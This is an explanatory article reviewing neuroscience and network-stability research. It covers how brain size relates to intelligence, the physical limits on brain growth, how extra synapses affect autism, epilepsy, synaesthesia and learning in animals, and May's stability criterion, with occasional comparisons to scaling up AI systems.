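All people have brains of the same basic design, so comparing people avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers measure how strongly brain volume and test scores are linked with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line.

Early estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence were too high. The first study to use MRI, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) traces how the figure fell as researchers pooled more studies, to 0.37 for 858 people in 2003, 0.29 for 1,530 in 2005, and 0.24 for 8,036 in 2015. Selective publication was part of the reason. In the 2015 analysis, by the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, the correlation was 0.30 in published results but only 0.17 in unpublished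 ones.

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, repeated the analysis with 194 samples and more than 26,000 people, and again found a correlation of 0.24. They also recalculated it in many other ways, varying which studies they included and how they combined them. Reasonable choices gave results from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of the results were no higher than 0.26.

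Nave and colleagues avoided selective publication by registering their plan before analysing the data. They used brain scans and test scores from 13,608 British adults over 40 in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and allowed for sex, age, height, social and economic status, and genetic ancestry. The correlation between brain size and test scores was 0.19. It came mainly from grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, and was similar for men and women and at different ages.

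Nave and colleagues relied mainly on a crude test, with 13 questions to answer in two minutes. An unreliable test makes any correlation look weaker than it is, and when people took this one more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.65, the observed 0.19 becomes about 0.24, the same as the pooled estimate. The true correction would be slightly smaller, because the researchers averaged the scores of people who had taken the test several times. Better tests may reveal a stronger link. In a 2017 reanalysis of published studies of healthy people, Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates found a correlation of 0.39 for the best intelligence tests and 0.21 for the weakest.

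Squaring the correlation between brain volume and IQ gives the share of the variation in IQ that goes with variation in brain volume. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average, is 15 points for IQ, so multiplying the unsquared correlation by 15 gives the expected difference in IQ for each standard deviation of brain volume.

| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variation | IQ points per standard deviation of volume |
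|---|---|---|---|
| Nave and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.6% | 2.9 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | 0.24 | 5.8% | 3.6 |
| Gignac and Bates, best tests | 0.39 | 15% | 5.9 |

The differences in IQ linked to brain size are small. At a correlation of 0.24, if you picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58 per cent of the time. Penn Today quotes an even lower estimate from Nave's team, that brain size accounts for 2 per cent of the variation in performance. A correlation of 0.19 implies 3.6 per cent. The team's figure is probably lower because they had already taken into account sex and height, which are correlated with brain volume.

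If the trend stayed linear, and one standard deviation of brain volume were a tenth of the average (a round figure), a brain 25 per cent larger than average would go with about 9 extra IQ points, and one twice the average size with 36. The second figure is only an extrapolation, because no healthy person has a brain anywhere near that size. A gain of 36 points would make an average person exceptionally clever, but not superintelligent.

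### Does the extra volume cause the higher scores?

Brain size can correlate with intelligence even if size itself gives no benefit. Children who eat well, stay healthy and go to good schools may grow larger brains and also learn more. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they usually share a home and chance decides which of their parents' genes each inherits. In 2019, James Lee and colleagues made this comparison in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, though the link was weak. Earlier studies had found no such tendency, but they were much smaller.

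Genetic evidence fits that result. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume*, identified genes associated with both brain volume and intelligence. Such a gene might raise intelligence by enlarging the brain, or it might affect size and intelligence separately, for example by improving both how neurons grow and how they signal. The sibling comparison can't rule out the second possibility either.

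Comparing men and women raises another puzzle. Deaner notes that men generally have larger brains, yet there are no consistent differences in IQ between the sexes. The benefit of greater brain volume within each sex therefore doesn't appear when the sexes are compared.

Volume may also be a poor guide to how many neurons a person has. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies of the human cortex, in which the highest neuron count was at least about twice the lowest. Researchers count neurons in brains after death, so they can't compare the counts with the IQs of living people. The number of cortical neurons could matter much more than volume does, or hardly at all.

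### When brains grow larger than usual

Animal experiments give better evidence about cause, because the researchers decide which brains to enlarge. In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. Brain size changed within a few generations, and females from the large-brained lines did better at a numerical learning task than females from the small-brained lines. But fish from the large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, as one would expect if brain tissue competes with the rest of the body for energy.

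The guppy results are encouraging for anyone who wants to enlarge a mind, because the harm was to digestion and reproduction, which an AI doesn't have. But the improvement was in a single kind of task, and breeding for brain size may also have changed other features of the brain.

A more targeted experiment gave mice one gene, ARHGAP11B, which exists only in humans and makes certain cells in the developing cortex divide more, producing more neurons. In 2021, Lei Xing and colleagues reported that mice with the gene grew a larger neocortex and were better at adjusting what they had learned when circumstances changed. Their brains could evidently use at least some extra cortex that their ancestors never had. But, as in human evolution, the extra neurons were there from early development.

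Uncontrolled growth can do harm. The gene PTEN restrains cell growth. People born with one faulty copy often have very large heads, and some have autism or an intellectual disability. The faulty gene also affects the size of individual neurons and how they connect, so it is hard to say whether the excess tissue causes the problems or merely accompanies them. Autism may also involve surplus synapses, which can occur in a brain of any size.

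These cases suggest that the way a brain grows matters more than its final size. The extra tissue in the guppies and mice formed as part of an otherwise working brain, whereas PTEN disorders affect the control of growth itself. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the guppies and mice had only modestly larger brains and doctors are more likely to examine people whose large heads come with other problems.

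### Why brains can't keep growing

Even a well-organised brain would run into physical limits. The first is the space its wiring takes up. If every neuron connected to a fixed share of the others, a brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many connections. Large brains avoid this by dividing into modules, with many connections inside each and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that the many specialised areas of a large brain are mostly a way of coping with this problem and don't show that the animal is cleverer.

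Wiring still takes up a growing share of the tissue. In the elephant's cortex, the white matter, which is mostly long nerve fibres, weighed 1,382 grams, almost as much as the 1,432 grams of grey matter. Dropping the long connections isn't a good solution either. In a 2014 study that Scientific American describes, people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate steps tended to have higher IQs.

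Distance also causes delay. Bostrom's limit of about 0.11 cubic metres for a brain comes from a short calculation. In 10 milliseconds, a signal travelling at 120 metres a second covers

120 × 0.01 = 1.2 metres,

so a message and its reply can cross a brain no more than 0.6 metres wide. A sphere of that width has roughly 80 times the volume of a human brain. The real limit is tighter, since many fibres are slower. At 12 metres a second, the widest possible span would be 6 centimetres, which is less than the width of a human head. Thicker fibres are faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles the energy it uses and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster.

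Energy also limits how many neurons a brain can have. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) estimated how much glucose each neuron uses in six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that the amount varied by only 40 per cent. Doubling the number of neurons therefore roughly doubles the energy the brain needs. Great apes spend up to eight hours a day looking for food to support bodies and brains of their size. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could sustain more neurons only because cooking let them get more energy from the same food.

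All the energy a brain uses ends up as heat. If a brain doubled in width and kept its shape, it would have eight times the volume but only four times the surface area. Each square centimetre of surface would have to lose twice as much heat unless the blood carried more of it away.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances and save energy, but they would be less reliable. A neuron produces its pulses with ion channels, tiny gates in its outer membrane that heat can open at random. A thick fibre has so many channels that one opening by accident makes no difference. According to the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, the thinnest fibres in the brain probably already send about six accidental pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

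None of this sets an exact maximum. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Laughlin says he doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects each addition of brain tissue to bring a smaller improvement.

### Which of these limits apply to computers?

Computers don't have the limits that come from being an animal. Engineers can also replace a design that has reached its limit, whereas evolution has to modify what already exists.

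A larger network still needs more electricity and cooling, but its owner can pay for both and can spread the machine out so that the heat has more surface to escape from. Noise also increases as transistors, the electronic switches in a chip, get smaller. According to Scientific American, at a small enough scale, the position of a single atom can change how a transistor behaves. But digital circuits turn each signal back into a clean 0 or 1 before passing it on, so small errors don't accumulate as they do in a chain of noisy neurons.

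Wiring remains a problem too. Designers of a large artificial network can leave out most of the possible connections, but they face the same tradeoff found in brains between local links, which use few resources, and long ones, which use many.

Because signals take time to travel, a computer can be much larger than a brain only if it doesn't need to be fast. At the speed of light, a message and its reply can cross 1,500 kilometres in Bostrom's 10 milliseconds. A processor running at 2 billion cycles a second completes 20 million cycles in that time. Light travels only 15 centimetres in each cycle. Two data centres 100 kilometres apart need at least two thirds of a millisecond to exchange a message and a reply, during which each processor could complete more than a million cycles. An AI spread over both could be enormous, but it would think quickly only if its two halves could do most of their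 work without exchanging messages.

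## What do surplus connections do to a human mind?

Every human brain has surplus connections for a while. At about age two, a child's synapses are roughly one and a half times as dense as an adult's, according to *Microglia and neuroinflammation*, a 2026 review. The brain then removes the excess over many years. When a surplus remains after this process, or forms later in life, the effects range from seizures to better learning.

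### How a young brain makes and removes synapses

Because genes can't specify each of the brain's trillions of connections, a young brain makes too many, and experience helps determine which ones last. Connections that often help make the receiving neuron fire tend to grow stronger, while those that rarely do tend to weaken. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, engulf some of the weak synapses. Neurons also dismantle synapses from the inside through autophagy, which is how cells recycle their worn-out parts. New synapses keep forming, so the total falls only when more are removed than formed.

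Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs on a neuron's branches. Researchers often count spines because they are easier to see than synapses. In one type of neuron in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps with planning and self-control, spines are densest at about age three, and pruning continues into a person's twenties (*Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells*). *Maturational Changes in Prefrontal and Amygdala Circuits in Adolescence* puts the peak later in childhood and estimates that about half of all prefrontal spines and synapses disappear during adolescence.

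These dates are uncertain because suitable brains are scarce. According to *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment*, the early study that made pruning famous included only one brain from a person between 7 and 25. *Protracted Functional and Structural Reorganization of Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2026) provides better evidence from MRI scans of living adolescents. Part of their prefrontal cortex lost tissue in a way that resembled pruning, then partly recovered in adulthood, although MRI can't show individual synapses. Pruning may also be less uniform than the averages suggest, since *Dendritic compartment-specific spine formation in layer 5 neurons underlies cortical circuit maturation* (2026) argues that new spines growing on particular parts of a neuron also help circuits mature during adolescence.

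A person's reasoning improves greatly during the same years in which the brain loses many synapses. This suggests that having the right connections can matter more than having many. It doesn't prove that the loss causes the improvement, because teenagers also gain experience and their nerve fibres come to carry signals faster.

### Spines and neurons in autism

Autism is a difference in development that affects how people communicate, respond to their senses and deal with change. It varies widely from person to person, and can bring strengths, such as close attention to detail, as well as difficulties. One theory is that autistic brains prune too few of their connections.

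The best-known evidence comes from Tang, Gudsnuk and colleagues (2014), in *Loss of mTOR-dependent macroautophagy causes autistic-like synaptic pruning deficits*. They examined brain tissue from 10 autistic and 10 non-autistic people after death, with five children and five teenagers in each group. The tissue came from an area of the temporal lobe that helps with language and social perception. They counted the spines on one type of neuron there, and found these averages for every 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre) of branch:

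| Group | Children | Teenagers | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | 11.4 | 6.2 | 45% |
| Autistic | 12.3 | 10.3 | 16% |

The autistic children had about 8 per cent more spines than the other children, while the autistic teenagers had about 66 per cent more than the other teenagers. This suggests that the surplus comes more from slow removal than from excessive growth. But the data come from very few people, and they compare different people at different ages because nobody can take such samples from the same person twice. Tang and colleagues also point out that researchers can't tell from the tissue of people who already have a diagnosis whether the surplus came before their autistic traits.

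To find out what might slow the removal, the researchers examined mTOR, a protein that promotes cell growth and suppresses autophagy. They found signs of high mTOR activity and low autophagy in the tissue from autistic people. They then studied mice with one faulty copy of Tsc2, a gene that normally restrains mTOR. These mice had about as many spines as other mice at three weeks old but many more by 30 days, and they showed less interest than usual in unfamiliar mice. A week of treatment with rapamycin, a drug that inhibits mTOR, brought their pruning and social behaviour to normal levels.

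In another group of mice, the researchers disabled autophagy itself in forebrain neurons. Ordinary mice lost 26 per cent of their spines over about nine days, but these mice lost only 8 per cent, and rapamycin didn't help them. Neurons in a dish showed the same problem more directly. In 12 hours, normal neurons formed about 12 per cent new spines and eliminated 13 per cent of the old ones. Neurons with impaired autophagy formed just as many but eliminated only 5 per cent.

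These experiments are strong evidence that a failure to remove synapses can create a surplus. They are weaker evidence that the surplus changed how the mice behaved. Autophagy also clears damaged proteins and other debris, and a buildup of these could disturb a neuron however many spines it has. In mice with both mutations, rapamycin restored a little of the pruning but none of the social behaviour.

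A surplus of neurons would need a different explanation, since most cortical neurons form before birth. In 2011, Eric Courchesne and colleagues counted neurons in the prefrontal cortex of seven autistic children and six others. According to *Neurobiological Abnormalities in the First Few Years of Life*, the autistic children had 67 per cent more neurons there, and their brains were unusually heavy for their age. But *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions* lists several studies that found no difference in various parts of the cortex, and *The Protracted Maturation of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal Neurons* describes the counts as often contradictory. Each study examined so few brains that some autistic people could easily have a large surplus while others have none.

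### What brain scans add

Scans can include many more people, but the most common kind, functional MRI, doesn't count connections. It tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of activity. If two areas become more and less active at the same times, researchers call them functionally connected. The areas might have strong direct links, or they might both be responding to a third area.

Early scans of autistic people suggested weak connectivity between distant parts of the brain. But in 2013, Kaustubh Supekar and colleagues found hyperconnectivity throughout the brains of autistic children scanned at rest. *Abnormalities in the zinc-metalloprotease-BDNF axis may contribute to megalencephaly and cortical hyperconnectivity* notes that most earlier studies had examined adults, so age might explain the disagreement. *Reconceptualizing functional brain connectivity in autism from a developmental perspective*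 lists several small studies that fit this idea, with stronger connectivity in children of about 10 and weaker connectivity in teenagers. It also includes a study that found weaker links between the two halves of the brain in toddlers, so a simple change from surplus to shortage can't fully explain the results.

Larger collections of scans haven't settled the matter. In 2014, Adriana Di Martino and colleagues analysed scans of hundreds of autistic and non-autistic males from many research centres. They found both weaker and stronger connections in the autistic group, and the weaker ones were more common. How people move in the scanner and how researchers process the images can also change the result.

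There is some evidence that surplus synapses can cause hyperconnectivity in a brain scan. In *mTOR-related synaptic pathology causes autism spectrum disorder-associated functional hyperconnectivity* (2021), mice with a faulty Tsc2 gene had both too many dendritic spines and unusually strong functional connectivity, and inhibiting mTOR reduced both. A similar surplus could plausibly explain the hyperconnectivity in some autistic people's scans, but it can also have other causes.

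Hyperconnectivity is not necessarily a problem. Some studies associate it with greater social difficulties, and Rodríguez‐Herreros, Mheich and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Network Overconnectivity Relates to Sensory, Cognitive, and Social Dimensions*, linked it to several aspects of young autistic children's development. But in *Increased heterogeneity and task-related reconfiguration of functional connectivity during a lexicosemantic task*, autistic participants had to decide whether strings of letters were real words, and those who performed as well as non-autistic people had more of the extra connectivity than those who did worse. They may have been using it to compensate for a difficulty elsewhere.

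### Fewer synapses in autistic adults

Researchers using a newer method to measure synapses in living people have mostly found fewer of them in autistic adults. They inject a radioactive tracer that sticks to SV2A, a protein in the nerve endings that send signals across synapses, and use a PET scanner to measure how much of the tracer each part of the brain holds. In 2024, David Matuskey and colleagues used this method with 12 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults. According to SciTechDaily, synaptic density was 17 per cent lower across the whole brain in the autistic group.

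A larger study, *Reduced synaptic density in autistic adults and a mouse model* (2026), found a smaller difference. It compared 30 autistic adults with 52 others, and the tracer measure was 5.8 per cent lower in the autistic group across the areas the researchers had chosen in advance. People with more autistic traits also tended to have lower readings. The researchers also tested three kinds of mice used to study autism. One had less of the synaptic marker in many parts of the brain, another had less in one area and more in a second, and the third did not differ from ordinary mice. Autism has many genetic causes, and they may not all affect synapses in the same way.

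Griffioen-Järfalk, Bolin and colleagues (2025), in *No differences in synaptic density in twins with autism*, scanned seven pairs of twins in which one twin was autistic and the other was not, or was less so. They found no significant difference within the pairs, though such a small group could easily miss a difference of 5 or 6 per cent. They also warned about how researchers calculate the tracer measure. One common formula is

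binding = (signal in the target area − signal in a reference area) ÷ signal in the reference area.

The reference area is white matter, which should contain almost no SV2A. If the signal is 20 in the area being measured and 5 in the reference area, binding is 3. If the reference signal were 5.2 instead, binding would fall to about 2.85, a drop of 5 per cent with no loss of synapses. This is a serious concern because white matter does differ in some autistic people. But the 2026 study also got consistent results with a measure that doesn't depend on a reference area, so white matter probably doesn't explain the entire difference.

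The spine counts and the PET scans could both be right. Tang and colleagues counted spines on a single type of neuron in children and teenagers, while the PET studies measured excitatory and inhibitory synapses together in adults. The Transmitter's *Synaptic anomalies in autistic people support imbalance hypothesis* describes a study that measured the two types of synapse separately. Verónica Martínez-Cerdeño and her team examined prefrontal tissue from 10 autistic and 10 non-autistic people aged 7 to 46. The autistic group had more excitatory synapses in the upper layers and fewer inhibitory synapses in every layer.

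Suppose a piece of cortex has 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses. If it had 82 and 12 instead, it would have 6 per cent fewer synapses in total, but the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory would rise from 4 to nearly 7. A PET scan would show a shortage even though the tissue had become more excitable. This is only a possible explanation, and, as the autism researcher Chirag Mehra told The Transmitter, it isn't clear whether the differences in synapses cause autistic traits or help the brain to adapt.

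### Epilepsy and new excitatory loops

Epilepsy, a tendency to have repeated seizures, is the clearest example of how new connections could do harm. In its most studied form, seizures begin in or near the hippocampus, a part of the temporal lobe that is essential for memory. Signals enter the hippocampus through a layer of granule cells. Normally these cells hardly excite one another, and they activate inhibitory neurons that keep the layer quiet. Both help stop a burst of activity from spreading.

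An injury or a prolonged seizure can kill some of the neurons to which granule cells send their signals. The granule cells then sprout new fibres, many of which grow back to form excitatory synapses on other granule cells. Activity that used to leave the granule cell layer can now return to it. In 1989, Thomas Sutula and colleagues found this sprouting in hippocampal tissue that surgeons had removed from people with epilepsy.

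Which cells gain the connections may matter a great deal. In 2008, Robert Morgan and Ivan Soltesz simulated this part of the hippocampus and gave a few granule cells unusually many connections. These hub cells made the simulated network much more excitable. A hub with many inputs is easy to set off, because activity almost anywhere may reach it, and when it fires it sets off many other cells. The same number of connections spread evenly over all the cells wouldn't give activity such a shortcut through the network.

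A 2011 experiment complicates this account. Paul Buckmaster and Felicia Lew gave rapamycin to mice after a prolonged seizure. The drug greatly reduced the sprouting, but the mice later had about as many seizures as untreated ones. The new fibres may therefore be mostly a result of the damage, or other changes may be enough to cause seizures without them. For example, some inhibitory neurons also die. Some sprouted fibres connect to the inhibitory neurons that remain, which could even help to restrain activity.

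Epilepsy is common among autistic people, and mTOR may be part of the reason. *mTOR-Related Cell-Clearing Systems in Epileptic Seizures, an Update* links overactive mTOR to both poor pruning and seizures. A drug related to rapamycin reduces seizures in people with tuberous sclerosis, a disorder in which faulty Tsc genes leave mTOR overactive. But mTOR also affects neuron size and the development of the cortex, so the drug's effect doesn't prove that surplus synapses caused the seizures.

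### Synaesthesia, a milder kind of crosstalk

People with synaesthesia have additional experiences, such as seeing the letter A as red or experiencing musical notes as having colours. These pairings usually begin in childhood and hardly change over the years. Most people who have them don't regard them as an illness.

In 2001, Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard proposed that extra wiring causes synaesthesia. The brain area that recognises written letters is next to one that processes colour, and if pruning left too many links between the two, a letter could activate the colour area directly. The same year, Peter Grossenbacher and Christopher Lovelace suggested the disinhibition theory, in which the wiring is ordinary. Every brain has pathways that carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, and in synaesthesia the brain may fail to inhibit some of those signals.

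Each theory has some support. In 2007, Romke Rouw and Steven Scholte used a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, and found signs of stronger connections in people who see letters in colour. But Jean-Michel Hupé and Michel Dojat reviewed the scanning literature in 2015 and found no convincing difference in brain structure that was consistent across studies. Some people who take LSD report synaesthesia-like experiences within hours, far too soon for new pathways to grow between brain areas, which supports disinhibition. Those experiences are less consistent than lifelong synaesthesia, though, so they may not have the same cause. The two theories are also compatible, since extra connections could make certain pairings possible and weak inhibition could let them reach awareness.

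Synaesthetes tend to do somewhat better than other people on certain memory tests, especially those that involve words or colours, probably because a coloured word gives them an extra cue. Synaesthesia can also get in the way. A person who sees 5 as green takes longer to name the colour of a 5 printed in red ink.

The psychologist Alexander Luria described a much more extreme case in *The Mind of a Mnemonist*. Solomon Shereshevsky had strong synaesthesia and could recall long lists of words years after hearing them, but the images that words produced often distracted him from the meaning of a passage, and he found faces hard to remember. His case illustrates how additional associations can improve memory while making irrelevant details harder to ignore, though one person can't show what synaesthesia usually does.

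### Schizophrenia and the loss of synapses

People with schizophrenia may see significance in coincidences, hear voices or lose track of what they are saying. The leading theory is that they have too few synapses, rather than the surplus these symptoms might suggest. Symptoms usually appear in adolescence or early adulthood, and in the early 1980s the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg suggested that the pruning of synapses at that age had gone wrong.

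Later research fits this idea fairly well. *Emerging Roles of Complement in Psychiatric Disorders* reports that people with schizophrenia have fewer spines in the upper layers of the cortex, and that their cortex thins more than is normal during development. PET scans with the same tracer as in the autism studies have found lower levels of the synaptic marker in living patients (*The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia version III*). These findings don't prove that pruning is the cause, because the brain could have formed too few synapses, or illness or long treatment could have affected them.

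Genetic evidence links schizophrenia to pruning more directly. In 2016, Aswin Sekar and colleagues compared the DNA of tens of thousands of people with and without schizophrenia. They focused on C4, a gene whose products belong to the complement system, a set of proteins that tag things for immune cells to remove. In the brain, these proteins can tag synapses for microglia to engulf. C4 comes in two forms, C4A and C4B, and people have different numbers of copies of each. According to *Complement System in Brain Architecture and Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, the variants that lead to the most C4A were most strongly associated with schizophrenia, and C4A was more active in brain tissue from people with the illness.

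Experiments on mice suggest how the risk might build up. Mice with excess C4A seem largely normal early in life, according to *A vicious cycle of microglial dysfunction* (2026). In adolescence, their microglia consume more synaptic material, and the mice lose spines in the prefrontal cortex and develop cognitive and social problems. In people, the gene raises the risk only modestly, and many who carry the riskier variants never become ill. But the evidence as a whole makes schizophrenia a poor example of harm from too many connections and, if anything, an example of harm from removing too many.

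### Animals that learned better with more connections

Researchers have also deliberately given animals extra connections, and some of those animals learned better. *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function* (Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes mice given SRGAP2C, a gene that appeared in our ancestors 2 to 3 million years ago, before the main increase in brain size. The gene is an incomplete copy of an older one that regulates how synapses form and mature, and it interferes with the original.

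To find where the new connections came from, the researchers infected selected neurons with a modified rabies virus. The virus moves backwards across a single synapse, so it marks the cells that send signals directly to those neurons. Neurons with the human gene received input from more cells in the same part of the cortex and in distant cortical areas, but not from more cells deeper in the brain. The additional local input came from excitatory neurons, while the number of inhibitory neurons sending input stayed the same.

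When the researchers brushed the whiskers of the mice with extra inputs, 34 per cent of the neurons they monitored became more active, compared with 23 per cent in ordinary mice. Between touches, the altered mice's neurons were quieter than usual, so the extra inputs hadn't simply made the cortex noisier. A computer program could also tell more accurately from these neurons' activity whether something was touching the whiskers.

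The mice then had to learn to lick one spout after feeling a rough surface and another after feeling a slightly different one. The researchers trained about 40 mice, in two separate groups, for up to 50 daily sessions. About 90 per cent of the mice with the human gene reached 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent of the others. This is a large improvement, but only in one skill. The altered mice also grew up with the extra connections, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that better-timed inhibition may have contributed to the improvement.

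The human gene SRGAP2C also affects how fast synapses mature. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports that monkeys with the gene had denser synapses that matured more slowly, and that their hand control improved. Slow development may leave more time for experience to shape each circuit, an idea that the researchers in The Transmitter's *Protein tug-of-war controls pace of synaptic development, sets human brains apart* plan to test. Faulty versions of another gene in the same process, SYNGAP1, impair learning.

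Other experiments strengthen existing connections. NMDA receptors are molecules at the synapse that let in calcium when a signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already active. This calcium can strengthen the synapse for a long time. A component called NR2B keeps the receptors open longer, but it becomes less common as an animal grows up. In 1999, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra NR2B in the forebrain. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) reports that these mice were better at finding a platform hidden under water and at remembering where they had received a shock. They also learned more quickly that a once-dangerous signal had become safe, and kept their advantage in old age. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) reports similar benefits in rats.

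The extra NR2B also made the mice respond more strongly than usual to the lasting pain of inflammation, though they responded normally to brief pain. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* traces this to stronger signals in two areas that process pain. The change that helped one part of the brain learn about places apparently also helped other parts learn to respond more strongly to pain.

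Some other mice with improved memories became less flexible. One line with overactive mTOR remembered the location of shocks better than usual, but had trouble learning where the hidden platform was after researchers moved it. These mice also preferred familiar objects and showed more repetitive behaviour. In another line, synapses strengthened much more readily than normal, yet the mice were very poor at finding the platform. Lee lists 47 genetic changes that improve memory in mice, but most of the changes researchers have tried make it worse, so these 47 are a selected group.

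### Number, placement, timing and balance

The mice with SRGAP2C had more spines than usual but didn't learn worse. Mice with a faulty Tsc2 gene also had more spines, and they did show problems. This suggests that extra connections don't do harm simply by being numerous. Their location may matter too. In the SRGAP2C mice, Schmidt and colleagues found extra spines on the upper branches of neurons near the surface of the cortex, and no increase on the branches at the base of the cell. In the Tsc2 mice, Tang and colleagues studied a deeper type of neuron and found the extra spines on its base branches. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the mice had different genes and did different tasks.

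The effect of extra connections also seems to depend on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Moderately weaker inhibition can improve memory in mice, according to Lee, whereas runaway excitation causes seizures. The same number of new excitatory synapses could therefore help a brain with plenty of inhibition and endanger one that has lost some.

Most of the helpful additions were present while the animals grew up. The sprouting in epilepsy seems closer to an upgrade of an existing AI, since the new connections form in a mature network, but the comparison is still poor because the injury that sets off the sprouting also kills neurons. The owner of an AI could choose where each new connection went, give some of them negative strengths to act like inhibitory synapses, and keep training the network afterwards.

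An experiment from 2005 comes closer to an upgrade of a healthy adult. André Fischer and colleagues used mice in which they could switch on production of p25, a protein that activates an enzyme in neurons. When they switched it on briefly, the adult mice gained spines and synapses and became better at learning. When they left it on longer, learning suffered. Prolonged exposure to p25 also kills neurons, so this decline doesn't show that the new synapses had become harmful.

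## Why can a larger network become unstable or learn worse?

Researchers can change the number of connections in a mathematical model while keeping everything else fixed, which they can't do in a living brain. Such models show that a network's activity can become unstable as the network grows, and that the network can also learn less accurately even when its activity remains stable.

### When does a large system become unstable?

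In 1972, the ecologist Robert May asked whether a community of many interacting species should be stable. He described it as a system of n parts, each of which would return to its resting level after a disturbance if left alone. He then connected the parts at random. Each part has a probability C of being influenced by any other, and the influence is as likely to be negative as positive, with a typical strength s. If s is measured against each part's own tendency to return to rest, a large system is almost certainly stable when

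s × √(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the value is above 1.

Each part receives about nC influences with random signs. Many of these cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. The system stays stable as long as this effect is weaker than the parts' tendency to settle down.

In a system with 100 parts, a connection probability of 0.1 and a typical strength s of 0.3, each part has about ten inputs. The value is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, so the system is just stable. With 200 parts and no other change, each part has about 20 inputs and the value rises to 1.34. The fastest-growing disturbance would become about 30 times larger in ten units of time, where one unit is roughly how long a single part takes to settle. Dividing every strength by √2, which reduces s to about 0.21, brings the value back to 0.95. Doubling the connection probability instead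 of the number of parts has the same effect and the same remedy.

Making each part regulate itself more strongly can also stabilise a system, without weakening its connections. Allesina and Tang (2012) write the limit as d instead of 1, where d is the strength of this self-regulation. If d were 1.5, the system of 200 parts would be stable with its original connections. Dividing a system into groups can help too. May found that practically no random systems of 12 species were stable when 15 per cent of the possible links existed. When he divided the species into three separate groups of four, with the same total number of links, 35 per cent of the systems were stable. Stability is therefore another reason for large brains to have modules, besides saving space on wiring.

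May's result describes an average random system near its resting state, and no brain or useful AI is random. Learning can arrange connections so that they counteract disturbances. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, note that biological systems from cells upward are often large, complex and stable, contrary to what May's argument would suggest. His criterion is a good reason to be wary of adding random connections at full strength, but it can't show that a large system must fail.

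It can also underestimate instability, because it holds only when positive and negative influences cancel on average. If the average influence is 0.05 instead of zero and all the parts become more active together, ten inputs feed back half of the increase, 20 feed back all of it, and 40 feed back twice as much. This effect grows in direct proportion to the number of inputs, so dividing the strengths by the square root of that number doesn't fully offset it. A growing network therefore also needs enough inhibition to match its excitation.

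### Chaos in neural networks

In May's equations, an unstable disturbance grows forever, but a real neuron's firing rate is limited. In 1988, Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed large random networks of units whose output levels off when their input is strong. They found essentially the same boundary as May. Activity died away if the connections were weaker than a critical value, and became chaotic once they were stronger. The chaotic activity never settled down or repeated itself, and two almost identical starting states soon led to completely different activity.

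A chaotic mind would have trouble thinking reliably, since a tiny difference in what it perceived could lead to very different thoughts. But a network that is chaotic before training can still perform well afterwards. In 2009, David Sussillo and Larry Abbott trained random networks to produce chosen patterns, using strong feedback that suppressed the chaos during learning. Networks that had been chaotic before training learned faster and more accurately than those that had been quiet, probably because they started with a richer variety of activity. A network may therefore learn best if it starts slightly on the chaotic side of the boundary, as long as something brings its activity under control.

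Chaos of this kind needs loops, so that activity can return to the units that produced it. In a network that only passes signals forward, the equivalent problem is a signal that gets stronger in every layer. If each layer multiplied its strength by 1.34, the signal would be about 19 times as strong after ten layers. Designers usually prevent this by starting with random connection strengths that are smaller for units with more inputs, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs. Training a large model can still become unstable later.

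### Do living neurons make the same correction?

Neurons in a dish seem to follow nearly the same rule. Barral and Reyes (2016), in *Synaptic scaling rule preserves excitatory–inhibitory balance and salient neuronal network dynamics*, grew cortical neurons at different densities. Each neuron had more connections in denser cultures. They then measured, in pairs of neurons, how much a single pulse in one changed the voltage of the other. An excitatory pulse produced an average change of 4.3 millivolts in cultures with fewer than 100 neurons per square millimetre, but only 1.3 millivolts in cultures with more than 300.

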